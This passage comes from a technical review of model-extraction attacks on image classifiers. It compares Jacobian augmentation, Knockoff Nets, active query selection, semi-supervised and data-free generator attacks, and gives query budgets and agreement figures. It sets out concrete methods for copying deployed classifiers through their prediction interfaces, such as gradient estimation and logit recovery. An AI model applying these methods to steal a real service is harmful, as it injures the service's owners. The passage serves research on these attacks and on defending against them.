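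Test agreement was clearly lower in only two of the twelve comparisons, both on MNIST. It was 0.903 instead of 0.961 with Papernot and colleagues' attack, and 0.913 instead of 0.984 with T-RND. Inconsistent labels on real digits cannot explain these gaps, because they would still allow agreement of up to 0.997 on the MNIST test images.

With the attack of Papernot and colleagues on MNIST, the surrogates for the conventional and spiking targets began with almost equal agreement, about 72%, but those for the spiking target later fell behind. Their average agreement peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, then fell to 85.9% over the remaining 89,600. The drop occurred in two of the three runs.

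Moshruba and Parsa suspected that synthetic images had moved so far from real digits that the target labelled them inconsistently, and that these labels corrupted the training set. To test this, they submitted each image five times and kept the most frequent label. The repeats counted towards the budget, so it covered at most 20,480 different images. The late decline disappeared, which supports their explanation.

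Repeating queries left final test agreement unchanged at 0.902, even though the attacker had only a fifth as many different images. Random agreement rose from 0.378 to about 0.42, or from 59.5% to 65.8% of its limit.

Targeted transferability improved far more, from 0.019 to 0.120, close to the conventional target's 0.114. Non-targeted transferability rose from 0.245 to 0.636, higher than for the conventional target, but this score includes some label changes that would have happened even if the images had not been altered. The six-point gap in test agreement on MNIST remains unexplained.

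### Why later queries buy less

Returns diminish even when every query is a new natural image. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) measured this for logistic regression on seven datasets. The attacker submitted random examples from a pool and received only labels. If L is the number of queries, the share of test examples on which surrogate and target disagreed fell roughly as

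disagreement = A × L^(−ρ)

where A is a constant for each dataset. Theory predicts an exponent ρ of about 0.5, which means the attacker needs four times as many queries to halve the disagreement. Six of the seven measured exponents were between 0.32 and 0.80, so halving it took between 2.4 and 8.7 times as many queries. The seventh was 1.12.

*Attackers Can Do Better* provides a similar curve for a deep image classifier. Oliynyk and colleagues trained surrogates from scratch to copy a CIFAR-10 target that returned hard labels. They used either CIFAR-10 images, apparently the target's own training data, or images from a generative model.

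| Queries | Agreement, natural images | Agreement, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 23.1% |
| 5,000 | 73.0% | 40.8% |
| 10,000 | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 20,000 | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| 45,000 | 90.6% | 68.4% |

The exponent, calculated from the first and last rows, is about 0.44 for natural images and 0.23 for generated ones. It was 0.21 in Moshruba and Parsa's MNIST attack between 800 and 102,400 queries. Doubling the budget removes about 26% of the remaining disagreement at an exponent of 0.44, but only about 13% at 0.21. The tasks and networks differ, so these exponents are only a rough guide. They show that a flattening curve is normal and doesn't by itself prove that synthetic queries are redundant.

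The direct evidence of redundancy is the overlap described earlier, which Juuti and colleagues showed in a two-dimensional example. They did not count near-duplicates in the MNIST attack or check whether removing them restored the gains.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested altered images at a fixed query budget. After an initial batch of generated images, they used half of the remaining queries for new images and half for slightly altered copies of them. They made the copies with an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that alters the surrogate's label. Compared with submitting only new images, this changed agreement by −3.8 to +3.0 points and lowered it in 9 of 15 cases. An altered copy was therefore about as useful as a new image, or slightly less. The result may not apply to Jacobian-based augmentation, which repeatedly alters the same few images.

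Repeated alteration also takes the queries further from real images. In an attack that doubles the set each round, half of the images are within one step of a seed after three rounds, but only 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, are after ten. The spiking experiment shows that this can do harm when the target answers unfamiliar images inconsistently. Conventional targets answer consistently, and agreement with the one trained on MNIST kept rising to the end, though more slowly. No one has measured how much of that slowdown comes from distance, from redundancy or from the diminishing returns also seen with natural images.

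On CIFAR-10, the shortage of real images is probably the main problem. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 50.4% agreement with 1,000 natural images, twice what Moshruba and Parsa reached with 102,400 queries using the attack of Papernot and colleagues. A hundred photographs show only ten cats and ten trucks. Small pixel changes do not add new poses, backgrounds or breeds, so more queries with these altered images cannot teach the surrogate what other cats look like.

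Results from three papers fit this explanation. All used Jacobian-based augmentation on CIFAR-10, though with different targets and training settings.

| Source | Seeds | Queries | Test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshruba and Parsa | 100 | 102,400 | 24.4% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | 150 | 9,000 | 31.1% |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | 500 | 50,000 | 34.9% |

Agreement rises with the number of seeds, while the attack with the largest query budget has the lowest agreement. This suggests that more seeds increase agreement, but we can't confirm this from three attacks with different setups. A direct test would vary the number of seeds and the number of synthetic queries separately on one target.

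Shafran and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, although they measured accuracy instead of agreement and mostly gave the attacker full probabilities. With 5,000 of the target's own training images, their CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 79.2% accuracy, and with 25,000 it reached 92.1%, compared with the target's 95.5%. Adding queries with images from other sources improved the 25,000-image surrogate's accuracy by at most 1.4%.

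An attacker with only 500 real images gained more from extra queries, but the gain depended heavily on the type of image. When Shafran and colleagues filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with random pixels, the surrogate reached 47.2% accuracy. It reached 75.3% when they used photographs of house numbers instead, even though these are unrelated to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

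## Can a pool of unrelated photographs replace the seed images?

An attacker with no suitable seed images can submit unrelated photographs, for example from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million images in categories such as dog breeds, tools and vehicles. The target must assign each one to one of its own classes, so a road-sign classifier will label a photograph of a teapot as some kind of road sign. The attacker trains the surrogate on these answers. Oliynyk and colleagues list more than a dozen attacks that use images unrelated to the target's task. One of them reached 85% agreement on CIFAR-10, where the Jacobian-based attacks in the previous section reached 24% to 35%.

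### Why a meaningless label carries information

A classifier processes a photograph of a teapot in the same way as one of a road sign, by computing features such as edges, colours and shapes and combining them into a score for each class. The teapot's label depends on the same weights as a stop sign's label, so it gives the attacker some information about them.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the target uses only two features, the amount of red r and the roundness o, each between 0 and 1. It answers "stop" if

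3r − 2o > 0

and "limit" otherwise. The surrogate has so far learned the rule r − 2o > 0, which gives red too little weight. The attacker submits a photograph of a tomato with r = 0.8 and o = 0.9. The target's score is 0.6, so it answers "stop", but the surrogate's score is −1.0, so it predicts "limit". Retraining on the tomato raises the weight of red. This also helps with real signs, because the old surrogate would have labelled a stop sign with r = 0.7 and o = 0.6 as "limit", while the target labels it "stop".

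The photographs have to vary in the features that separate the target's classes, which random pixels do not. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained surrogates on the target's labels for 100,000 images of uniform noise. The surrogates agreed with the target 20.6% of the time on MNIST, 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on GTSRB. The researchers explain that the target rarely assigned some of its labels to noise, so the surrogates never learned to recognise those classes.

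Real images can fail for the same reason if they are too similar to one another. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) used scans of human retinas to attack classifiers for objects, birds, road signs and the CIFAR-10 classes. The surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

### Millions of photographs with hard labels

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers of their own and Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, a commercial service that recognises facial expressions. They submitted 3.4 million photographs from two public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, and recorded only the hard labels.

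For comparison, they also trained surrogates on images from the target's domain and on both sets together, always with the target's labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over classes with equal weight.

| Task | Classes | Target | Unrelated photographs | Domain images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| Objects | 9 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
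| Crosswalks in satellite images | 2 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| Azure Emotion API | 7 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 34.8 |

Surrogates trained only on unrelated photographs reached between 93.7% and 99.2% of the accuracy of the three local targets. Domain images also produced more accurate surrogates with the target's labels than with the true ones. On the object task, for example, accuracy was 90.0% with the target's labels and 82.1% with the true labels.

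Some of the supposedly unrelated photographs showed subjects similar to those in the object task. That task used nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all animals or vehicles, and ImageNet contains many of both. For the facial-expression task, the surrogate started from a network that other researchers had trained to recognise faces, so it had useful features for faces before the first query.

Unrelated photographs were also an inefficient use of queries. For facial expressions, a surrogate trained on 3.4 million of them was slightly less accurate than one trained on 65,660 images of faces. Labelling all 3.4 million through the Azure service still cost only $342 and took almost four days.

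Correia-Silva and colleagues report accuracy relative to the target, which is a poor measure of agreement when the target is often wrong. The Azure service classified only 35.1% of the test faces correctly, because the test images did not suit it. If the classes are of equal size, a surrogate with 34.1% accuracy could agree with the service on between 0% and 99% of the images.

### Random and adaptive selection

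*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. If the target classifies birds, for example, the attacker sees a list of probabilities but can't tell which kind of bird each one refers to. This attacker knows much less than the attackers studied by Papernot, Juuti and their colleagues.

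The simpler version of the attack draws photographs at random from the pool, submits them and trains the surrogate to reproduce the probabilities. The adaptive version uses reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats choices that have earned high rewards. It relies on the categories into which someone has already sorted the pool:

1. The program picks a category, such as "teapot", and submits photographs from it.
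2. It updates the surrogate with the target's answers.
3. It computes a reward. One possible reward is the surrogate's loss on the new photographs, which is high when the surrogate predicted the target's answers badly.
4. It raises the chance of picking categories that earned high rewards.

Orekondy and colleagues found that random photographs produced good surrogates, and that an adaptive version of the attack used queries more efficiently in some settings. They also report that an attacker could make a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

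Atli and colleagues repeated the random attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 categories, and added two targets. Both target and surrogate were ResNet34 networks pretrained on a large set of general photographs. The target returned full probabilities. The table compares the accuracies, in percent, with those of the original experiments.

| Task | Original target | Original surrogate | Repeated target | Repeated surrogate |
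|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 78.8 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 76.5 | 68.0 | 77.2 | 70.9 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 58.1 | 47.7 | 71.1 | 53.5 |
| GTSRB | | | 98.1 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | | | 94.6 | 88.2 |

Atli and colleagues reproduced the original results for objects and birds. For eye disease, their surrogate recovered a smaller share of the target's accuracy than in the original study, which they attribute to using a different target model that labelled the photographs differently.

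The pool did not need to contain the target's classes. ImageNet shares 42% of Caltech-256's labels and none of GTSRB's, yet both surrogates reached 97% of their target's accuracy. On GTSRB, the target's and surrogate's accuracies imply an agreement of at least 92.9%. The minimum for Caltech-256 is only 46.8%, because both models made many mistakes, which may or may not have been the same.

### Uncertainty, k-centre and boundary distance

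Pal and colleagues wanted to choose good queries from an unlabeled pool of photographs. In their attack, the attacker submits a random batch to the target classifier, trains a surrogate on the outputs and uses the surrogate to predict class probabilities for every photograph not yet submitted. These predictions require no queries to the target. The attacker uses them to choose the next batch, submits it, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats the cycle, usually ten times.

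They compared four rules for choosing the next batch.

**Uncertainty** picks the photographs with the highest entropy,

H(x) = −Σ p_c(x) · ln p_c(x)

where the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is high when the surrogate cannot decide. With three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give H = 0.69, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give H = 0.11. The attacker would submit the first photograph before the second.

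**K-centre** selects varied photographs. It treats each list of probabilities as a point in space and picks the photograph whose point is furthest from its nearest labelled point. It then counts that photograph as labelled before picking the next, so a batch cannot fill up with near-duplicates.

**Boundary distance** uses DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the surrogate's label. The photographs that need the least change lie closest to the surrogate's decision boundary. The attacker submits the original versions of these photographs and discards the altered ones.

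The **combined** rule draws up a shortlist by boundary distance and then uses k-centre to remove redundant photographs from it.

The pool contained 120,000 small ImageNet photographs. The targets were convolutional networks that returned hard labels, and the surrogates had the same architecture. The table shows test agreement in percent for the smallest and largest query budgets.

| Rule | MNIST, 10,000 | MNIST, 30,000 | CIFAR-10, 10,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | GTSRB, 10,000 | GTSRB, 30,000 |
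|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.6 | 97.4 | 63.8 | 76.8 | 67.7 | 83.8 |
| Uncertainty | 94.6 | 97.4 | 63.4 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 85.5 |
| K-centre | 95.8 | 98.0 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Boundary distance | 95.8 | 97.8 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 84.0 |
| Combined | 95.4 | 98.2 | 61.5 | 78.4 | 70.8 | 86.7 |

Careful selection helped only a little. Averaged over five budgets, k-centre beat random selection by 1.2 percentage points on MNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on GTSRB. Tripling the budget with random selection added 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on GTSRB. The largest reduction in queries was on GTSRB, where the combined rule reached 84.3% with 20,000 queries, slightly more than random selection reached with 30,000.

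Pal and colleagues describe the agreement at 30,000 queries as comparable to that from the full pool. This is true of MNIST, where the full pool gave 98.5%. On the other two datasets, the full pool gave 85.0% (CIFAR-10) and 93.7% (GTSRB), about seven points higher than the best rule.

Whether the target returned probabilities or hard labels affected agreement more than the selection rule did. With probabilities, 10,000 queries gave 77.3% agreement on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on GTSRB, about the same as 30,000 queries with hard labels. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments with natural seeds, probabilities added at most three points. They may help more here because an unrelated photograph seldom belongs clearly to any of the target's classes, so a hard label omits more of the information in the probabilities.

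Images from the target's domain still give more agreement per query. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, 20,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 86.3% agreement with a CIFAR-10 target that returned hard labels. Reaching 85.0% with the ImageNet pool took six times as many queries, though the target and training procedure were different.

### Natural pools against Jacobian-based augmentation

Pal and colleagues also ran Papernot and colleagues' attack on the same three tasks, but compared transferability instead of agreement. They altered the target's test images with FGSM at a strength of 0.25 and counted how many the target misclassified.

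| Dataset | Papernot and colleagues | Random photographs | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.28% | 49.77% | 59.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.61% | 85.76% | 84.25% |
| GTSRB | 84.83% | 93.41% | 93.83% |

Surrogates trained on unrelated photographs produced better adversarial examples than those from the Jacobian-based attack on all three datasets, even though that attack started with images from the right domain. Most of the advantage on GTSRB and all of it on CIFAR-10 came from the pool itself, since selecting photographs at random worked about as well as selecting them by boundary distance, or better. The selection rule made a clear difference only on MNIST.

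The only available comparison of agreement is between different papers. On MNIST, the combined rule reached 98.2% with 30,000 queries, while T-RND reached about the same with 102,400 queries and 100 real digits. An attacker who can draw or scan a few digits therefore gains little from a large pool except needing fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 random photographs gave about twice the agreement of any Jacobian-based attack. Differences in the targets can't easily explain a gap that large, which fits the earlier explanation that Jacobian-based attacks on CIFAR-10 mainly lack real images.

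### Small targets, hard labels and missing classes

Atli and colleagues then changed the conditions that had favoured the Knockoff attack. First, they replaced the pretrained targets with smaller networks trained from scratch and kept the pretrained ResNet34 as the surrogate.

| Target | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, pretrained ResNet34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
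| GTSRB, five layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 73% |

Changing only the architecture reduced surrogate accuracy much less. With a pretrained VGG16 surrogate and a pretrained ResNet34 target, surrogate accuracy was 90.1% on GTSRB and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. This supports the claim of Orekondy and colleagues that the attack works across architectures, at least when both networks are pretrained.

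Atli and colleagues conclude that the attack is less effective when the target does not rely on a pretrained model. Their experiment cannot show that the lack of pretraining was the cause, because the small targets also differed in depth and training method. Pal and colleagues describe no pretraining for their image classifiers, yet their GTSRB surrogate reached 93.7% agreement after 120,000 hard labels. The attack may therefore be less effective because of the mismatch between a small target and a large pretrained surrogate.

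Atli and colleagues next restricted the target to hard labels. The surrogate accuracies in their paper differ from those in their slides, so the table gives both, in percent.

| Task | Classes | Paper, probabilities | Paper, labels | Slides, probabilities | Slides, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 68.5 | 41.9 | 72.2 | 57.2 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
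| GTSRB | 43 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 88.2 | 84.4 |

The slides are probably more reliable. Their probability results match the main results in the paper, and the paper's text says that hard labels cause little or no loss on CIFAR-10, which fits the slides' loss of 3.8 points better than the paper's loss of 17.5. In both versions, the largest losses, between 15 and 37 points, are on the tasks with 200 or more classes. With that many classes, a hard label omits far more of the information in a full list of probabilities.

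These results do not refute *Knockoff Nets*. Orekondy and colleagues stated that their target returned probabilities, and they also tested shortened and rounded answers. Pretrained networks are free to download, so a real attacker would probably start from one, and many companies build their classifiers from them too. The attack is weaker against targets that do not return probabilities or were not built from a pretrained network.

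Average accuracy can also hide complete failures. In a poster on an earlier run, *Stealing Complex DNN Models*, the surrogate for GTSRB had 61% accuracy overall, with very uneven results for individual signs:

| GTSRB class | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 88% |
| 21 | 99% | 0% |
| 39 | 94% | 0% |
| 40 | 99% | 94% |

Atli and colleagues blame an unbalanced training set, which is a milder form of the problem with random pixels. The attacker cannot choose which labels the target gives to ImageNet photographs. If the target almost never labels a photograph "class 21", the surrogate gets almost no training examples of that class and learns not to predict it, however many photographs the attacker submits.

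The later run raised overall accuracy on GTSRB to 94.8%, but a class that makes up 1% of the test images could still have 0% accuracy and lower the average by only one point. On CIFAR-10, where the later paper gives results by class, accuracy again fell most in classes that the target had seldom predicted. It fell from 96% to 79% for horses and from 95% to 84% for deer, but only from 97% to 95% for cars.

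An attacker can count the labels as they arrive and try to correct the imbalance. Correia-Silva and colleagues discarded more than 40% of their images to match the class distribution of the target's training data, and found no benefit. Atli and colleagues suggest adding photographs for the rare classes instead, which would keep the labels already collected, but they did not test this.

### Unlabelled images from the target's domain

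Atli and colleagues also argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has no images from the target's domain. An attacker can find them through search engines, public datasets or data vendors. The main constraint is then the number of queries, and semi-supervised learning reduces how many are needed by training the surrogate on images that the attacker never submits.

Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, described earlier, for this purpose. In addition to the usual loss on labelled images, MixMatch has a second loss that trains the surrogate to match the labels MixMatch has guessed for the unlabelled images. The surrogate learns from the unlabelled images which photographs resemble each other, so a few labels from the target can be enough to label many images.

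The table shows accuracy in percent against targets with 97.36% accuracy on SVHN, the set of house numbers, and 95.75% on CIFAR-10.

| Queries | SVHN surrogate | CIFAR-10 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95.82 | 87.98 |
| 4,000 | 97.07 | 93.29 |

On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch gave higher accuracy than 4,000 queries with ordinary training. These accuracies imply that agreement on CIFAR-10 was between 83.7% and 92.2% after 250 queries. Using unrelated photographs, Pal and colleagues needed 120,000 hard labels to reach 85.0% agreement with their own CIFAR-10 target.

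This efficiency depends on having the right unlabelled images. According to *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023), the attacker in these experiments queries a small subset of the target's training images, which few real attackers could do. Jagielski and colleagues defend the general assumption that attackers have unlabelled domain data by pointing out that someone who steals a classifier presumably has images they want to classify. That argument supports assuming access to images from the target's domain, but not to its training set.

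The gains were much smaller on commercial services. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) found that MixMatch raised agreement by about 1% against a Microsoft service and 5% against an Amazon one. MixMatch also lowered agreement on adversarial examples, by 2.9% in one comparison. The paper attributes this to MixMatch blending images, which smooths the surrogate's decision boundaries, while the target's boundaries curve sharply in places. An attacker who wants to craft adversarial examples may therefore do better without MixMatch.

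Research since 2025 still uses these attacks, though not always under their original conditions. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, treats querying with substitute or generated images as the normal approach for attackers who lack the training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets with adaptive selection and a loss-based reward, but takes the attacker's images from the same dataset as the target's. It uses 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. A high surrogate score in this setup would not show that unrelated photographs are enough, so readers need to check where the image pool came from when a result is labelled "Knockoff Nets".

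## Can generated images replace real ones altogether?

In data-free extraction, an attacker who has no real images trains a neural network, called a generator, to make the queries. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the attacker trains it to make images on which the surrogate still differs from the target. On CIFAR-10, this has produced surrogates with 88% to 91% accuracy, but it took 20 to 30 million queries to a target that returned probabilities. Later attacks need far fewer queries, mostly because they use real images in some form.

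### A contest between generator and surrogate

Let t(x) and s(x) be the lists of numbers that the target and the surrogate return for image x, and let D measure how far apart two such lists are. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The attack tries to solve

min over S, max over G: average over z of D( t(G(z)), s(G(z)) )

The attacker alternates between two training steps. In the first, they adjust the generator to increase D while keeping the surrogate fixed. In the second, they submit newly generated images to the target and adjust the surrogate to reduce D. Once the surrogate matches the target on one kind of image, that kind no longer gives a high D, so training pushes the generator towards other kinds. Unlike Jacobian-based augmentation, which can only move a seed image by a few fixed steps, a generator isn't limited to images close to a seed.

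This objective does not reward images for looking real. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) compares some of its generated images with real ones and finds no clear separation between object and background in the generated ones.

### Why the generator needs the target's gradient

Training the surrogate is straightforward, because the attacker can compute how its output depends on its own parameters. The generator is harder to train. If L is the value of D for one image and θ stands for the generator's parameters, the chain rule gives

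∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

The attacker can compute ∂x/∂θ from the generator, but not ∂L/∂x, the rate at which the disagreement changes with each pixel. That rate depends on both models' responses, and the attacker cannot compute gradients through the target.

Ignoring how the target's output changes with the image can train the generator in the wrong direction. Suppose that, for one image, the target gives "stop" a probability of 0.7 and the surrogate gives it 0.5. Brightening one pixel raises the target's probability at a rate of 0.6 and the surrogate's at a rate of 0.1, so the gap of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.5. An attacker who treated the target's probability as constant would see only the surrogate's rising towards it, and would darken the pixel to widen the gap. Darkening it by 0.1 would instead shrink the gap to 0.15.

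MAZE estimates the missing gradient with extra queries, as does DFME, which Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, developed at about the same time. Both attacks nudge the image in m random directions and record how the disagreement changes:

g = (1/m) × Σ d × [ L(x + εu_i) − L(x) ] / ε × u_i

The sum runs from i = 1 to m, d is the number of pixel values, u_i is a random direction of length 1, and ε is a small step, set to 0.001 in both attacks. The factor d is needed because a single random direction recovers, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

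Each estimate takes m + 1 queries, one for the original image and one for each of the m nudged versions. Changing the pixel values of a 32 × 32 colour image one at a time would take 3,073 queries. Both attacks estimate the gradient for the image rather than for the generator's parameters, which can number in the millions. They nudge the values just before the generator's last step, which squeezes them into the valid range, so that no query falls outside it.

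The attacks divide their queries differently. The table shows how many queries each attack makes per image in a training batch during one cycle of generator and surrogate training.

| | MAZE | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions (m) | 10 | 1 |
| Queries to train the generator | 11 | 2 |
| Queries to train the surrogate | 5 | 5 |
| Share of budget that trains the surrogate | 31% | 71% |

With one direction, DFME's gradient estimate is extremely rough, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with the true gradient. The estimate still points slightly towards greater disagreement, because the attacker reverses the direction whenever the nudge lowers L. When Truong and colleagues randomly flipped the sign half of the time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 20%. With the correct sign, the attack reached 85% after about 10 million queries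 using one or three directions, and after 20 million using ten.

### MAZE and DFME

Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE 30 million queries for each of four targets, all of which returned probabilities. They compared it with attacks that used images from another dataset, Jacobian-based augmentation from 100 seeds, or random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Target | MAZE | Other dataset | Jacobian steps | Noise |
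|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 62.7 | 37.6 |
| SVHN | 95.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 17.2 | 77.7 |
| GTSRB | 97.4 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 82.6 | 25.1 | 10.0 |

MAZE had the highest accuracy on three of the four datasets, but it had many more queries than the other attacks. Six rounds of Jacobian steps from 100 seeds produce only 6,400 images, and on GTSRB 100 seeds is about two per class. On GTSRB, the attack that used images from another dataset submitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and did slightly better than MAZE with 1/600 as many queries.

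Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 2 million for SVHN. Their surrogates reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the target, and 95.2% on SVHN, compared with 96.2%. Raising the CIFAR-10 budget to 30 million queries increased the surrogate's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

They attribute much of this to their choice of D. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. Its gradient shrinks as the surrogate approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. DFME instead sums the absolute differences between the models' logits. When DFME used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 76.7%.

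A prediction interface returns probabilities rather than logits, but the attacker can nearly recover the logits from them. The logarithm of each class's probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Subtracting the average logarithm removes the constant and leaves each logit minus the average logit. In the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the average logit was almost exactly zero, so the error was negligible. Skipping the subtraction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.2%.

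It is unclear how reliable the MAZE result on CIFAR-10 is. Truong and colleagues asked for the original code but were refused, and when they rebuilt MAZE from its description, it reached only 45.6% accuracy, about half the published figure. Their rerun also attacked a larger target with a smaller query budget, so it does not prove the original result wrong. Still, it suggests that these attacks depend heavily on their training settings, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their own query budgets exclude the queries used for tuning. Tuning would be hard for an attacker without real images, who has no test set on which to compare settings.

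Results on SVHN are weak evidence for either generator, because Truong and colleagues reached 84% accuracy there by submitting random images. They suggest that recognising digits is simple enough to learn from noise, but this can't be the whole explanation, because random images worked badly on MNIST, another digit dataset, in experiments by Juuti and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues.

These figures are all accuracies, but DFME's result on CIFAR-10 implies agreement between 83.6% and 92.6%. Accuracy has remained the main measure in later work, such as *CaBaGe* (2024), which trains several generators and reports agreement only in its supplement.

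### What 100 real images are worth

Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a version of MAZE for an attacker who has 100 images from the target's training data. A third network, the critic, learns to tell generated images from these real ones, and a new term in the generator's objective rewards images the critic scores as realistic. Training the critic requires no queries to the target. The table shows how many queries each version needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy.

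| Dataset | No real images | 100 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | over 30 million | 2.5 million |
| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 1.25 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million |

The Fashion-MNIST entry for the version without real images conflicts with the earlier result, in which MAZE reached 91% of the target's accuracy with exactly 30 million queries. Whichever is correct, using real images saves many queries. Each real photograph saved about 290,000 queries on GTSRB and about 200,000 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can find even a few suitable images therefore has little reason to do without them.

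Real images can also work better than generated ones when they come from a source similar to the target's training data. When Truong and colleagues queried their CIFAR-10 target with photographs from CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 93.5% accuracy, more than DFME achieved with 30 million queries. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and MNIST digits 37.2%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same larger collection, so this attacker had unusually suitable photographs.

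### Generators for targets that return hard labels

Gradient estimation mostly fails with hard labels. A nudge of 0.001 almost never changes the target's label, so the measured change in disagreement comes from the surrogate alone. The gradient estimate then has the same error as in the stop-sign example, where the attacker treated the target's answer as constant.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoid the problem by training the generator without the target. Their attack, DFMS-HL, replaces the disagreement objective with two others. One rewards images that a second network cannot distinguish from a set of example images. The other rewards batches that cover all classes evenly. If α_c is the average probability that the surrogate gives to class c over a batch, the generator is trained to minimise

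Σ α_c × ln α_c

With ten classes, this sum is −2.30 when all are equally common and 0 when every image falls in the same class. The surrogate supplies the probabilities, so the attacker queries the target model only to label the surrogate's training images. In one experiment, the class-balance term raised surrogate accuracy by about 6%.

The attack used about 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 4 billion for an earlier hard-label method. Its accuracy depended on the example images:

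| Target | Target accuracy | Example images | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | drawn shapes | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | drawn shapes | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% |

The drawn shapes are triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles, which a short program can place at random on a plain background. Only the runs with these shapes use no real images. Sanyal and colleagues say so in their text, but in their comparison tables they mark the whole method as data-free, including the runs with CIFAR-100 photographs. They mark Knockoff Nets the same way, although that attack submits only real photographs. Comparing the 92.1% with DFME's 88.1% as two data-free results would credit the attack for what the photographs contributed.

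The attacker also submits some of the example images to the target at the start, for the surrogate's first round of training. Sanyal and colleagues call the 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10 because none of the classes overlap, but the photographs in both datasets come from the same larger collection. On the CIFAR-100 target, the surrogate scored 29 points lower when shapes replaced the photographs, so a generator without real images works much better with ten classes than with a hundred.

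### Two surrogates in place of gradient estimates

Another way to avoid gradient estimation is to train two surrogates, S₁ and S₂, on the same answers. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, train the generator to make images on which the surrogates disagree with each other. The attacker owns both, so every gradient is available without extra queries. The method relies on the triangle inequality,

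‖s₁(x) − s₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖s₁(x) − t(x)‖ + ‖s₂(x) − t(x)‖

If the surrogates give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the target, and their errors must add up to at least the gap between them. For example, if they give "stop" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and the target gives 0.9, their errors add up to 1.0, while the gap is 0.4. However, the method can miss errors that the surrogates share. If both gave 0.2, both would be wrong by 0.7, but the generator would not be rewarded for producing that image because the surrogates agree.

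Each training cycle needs five queries per image instead of DFME's seven. Beetham and colleagues used 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2 million for the other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two-surrogate attack averages both surrogates' outputs.

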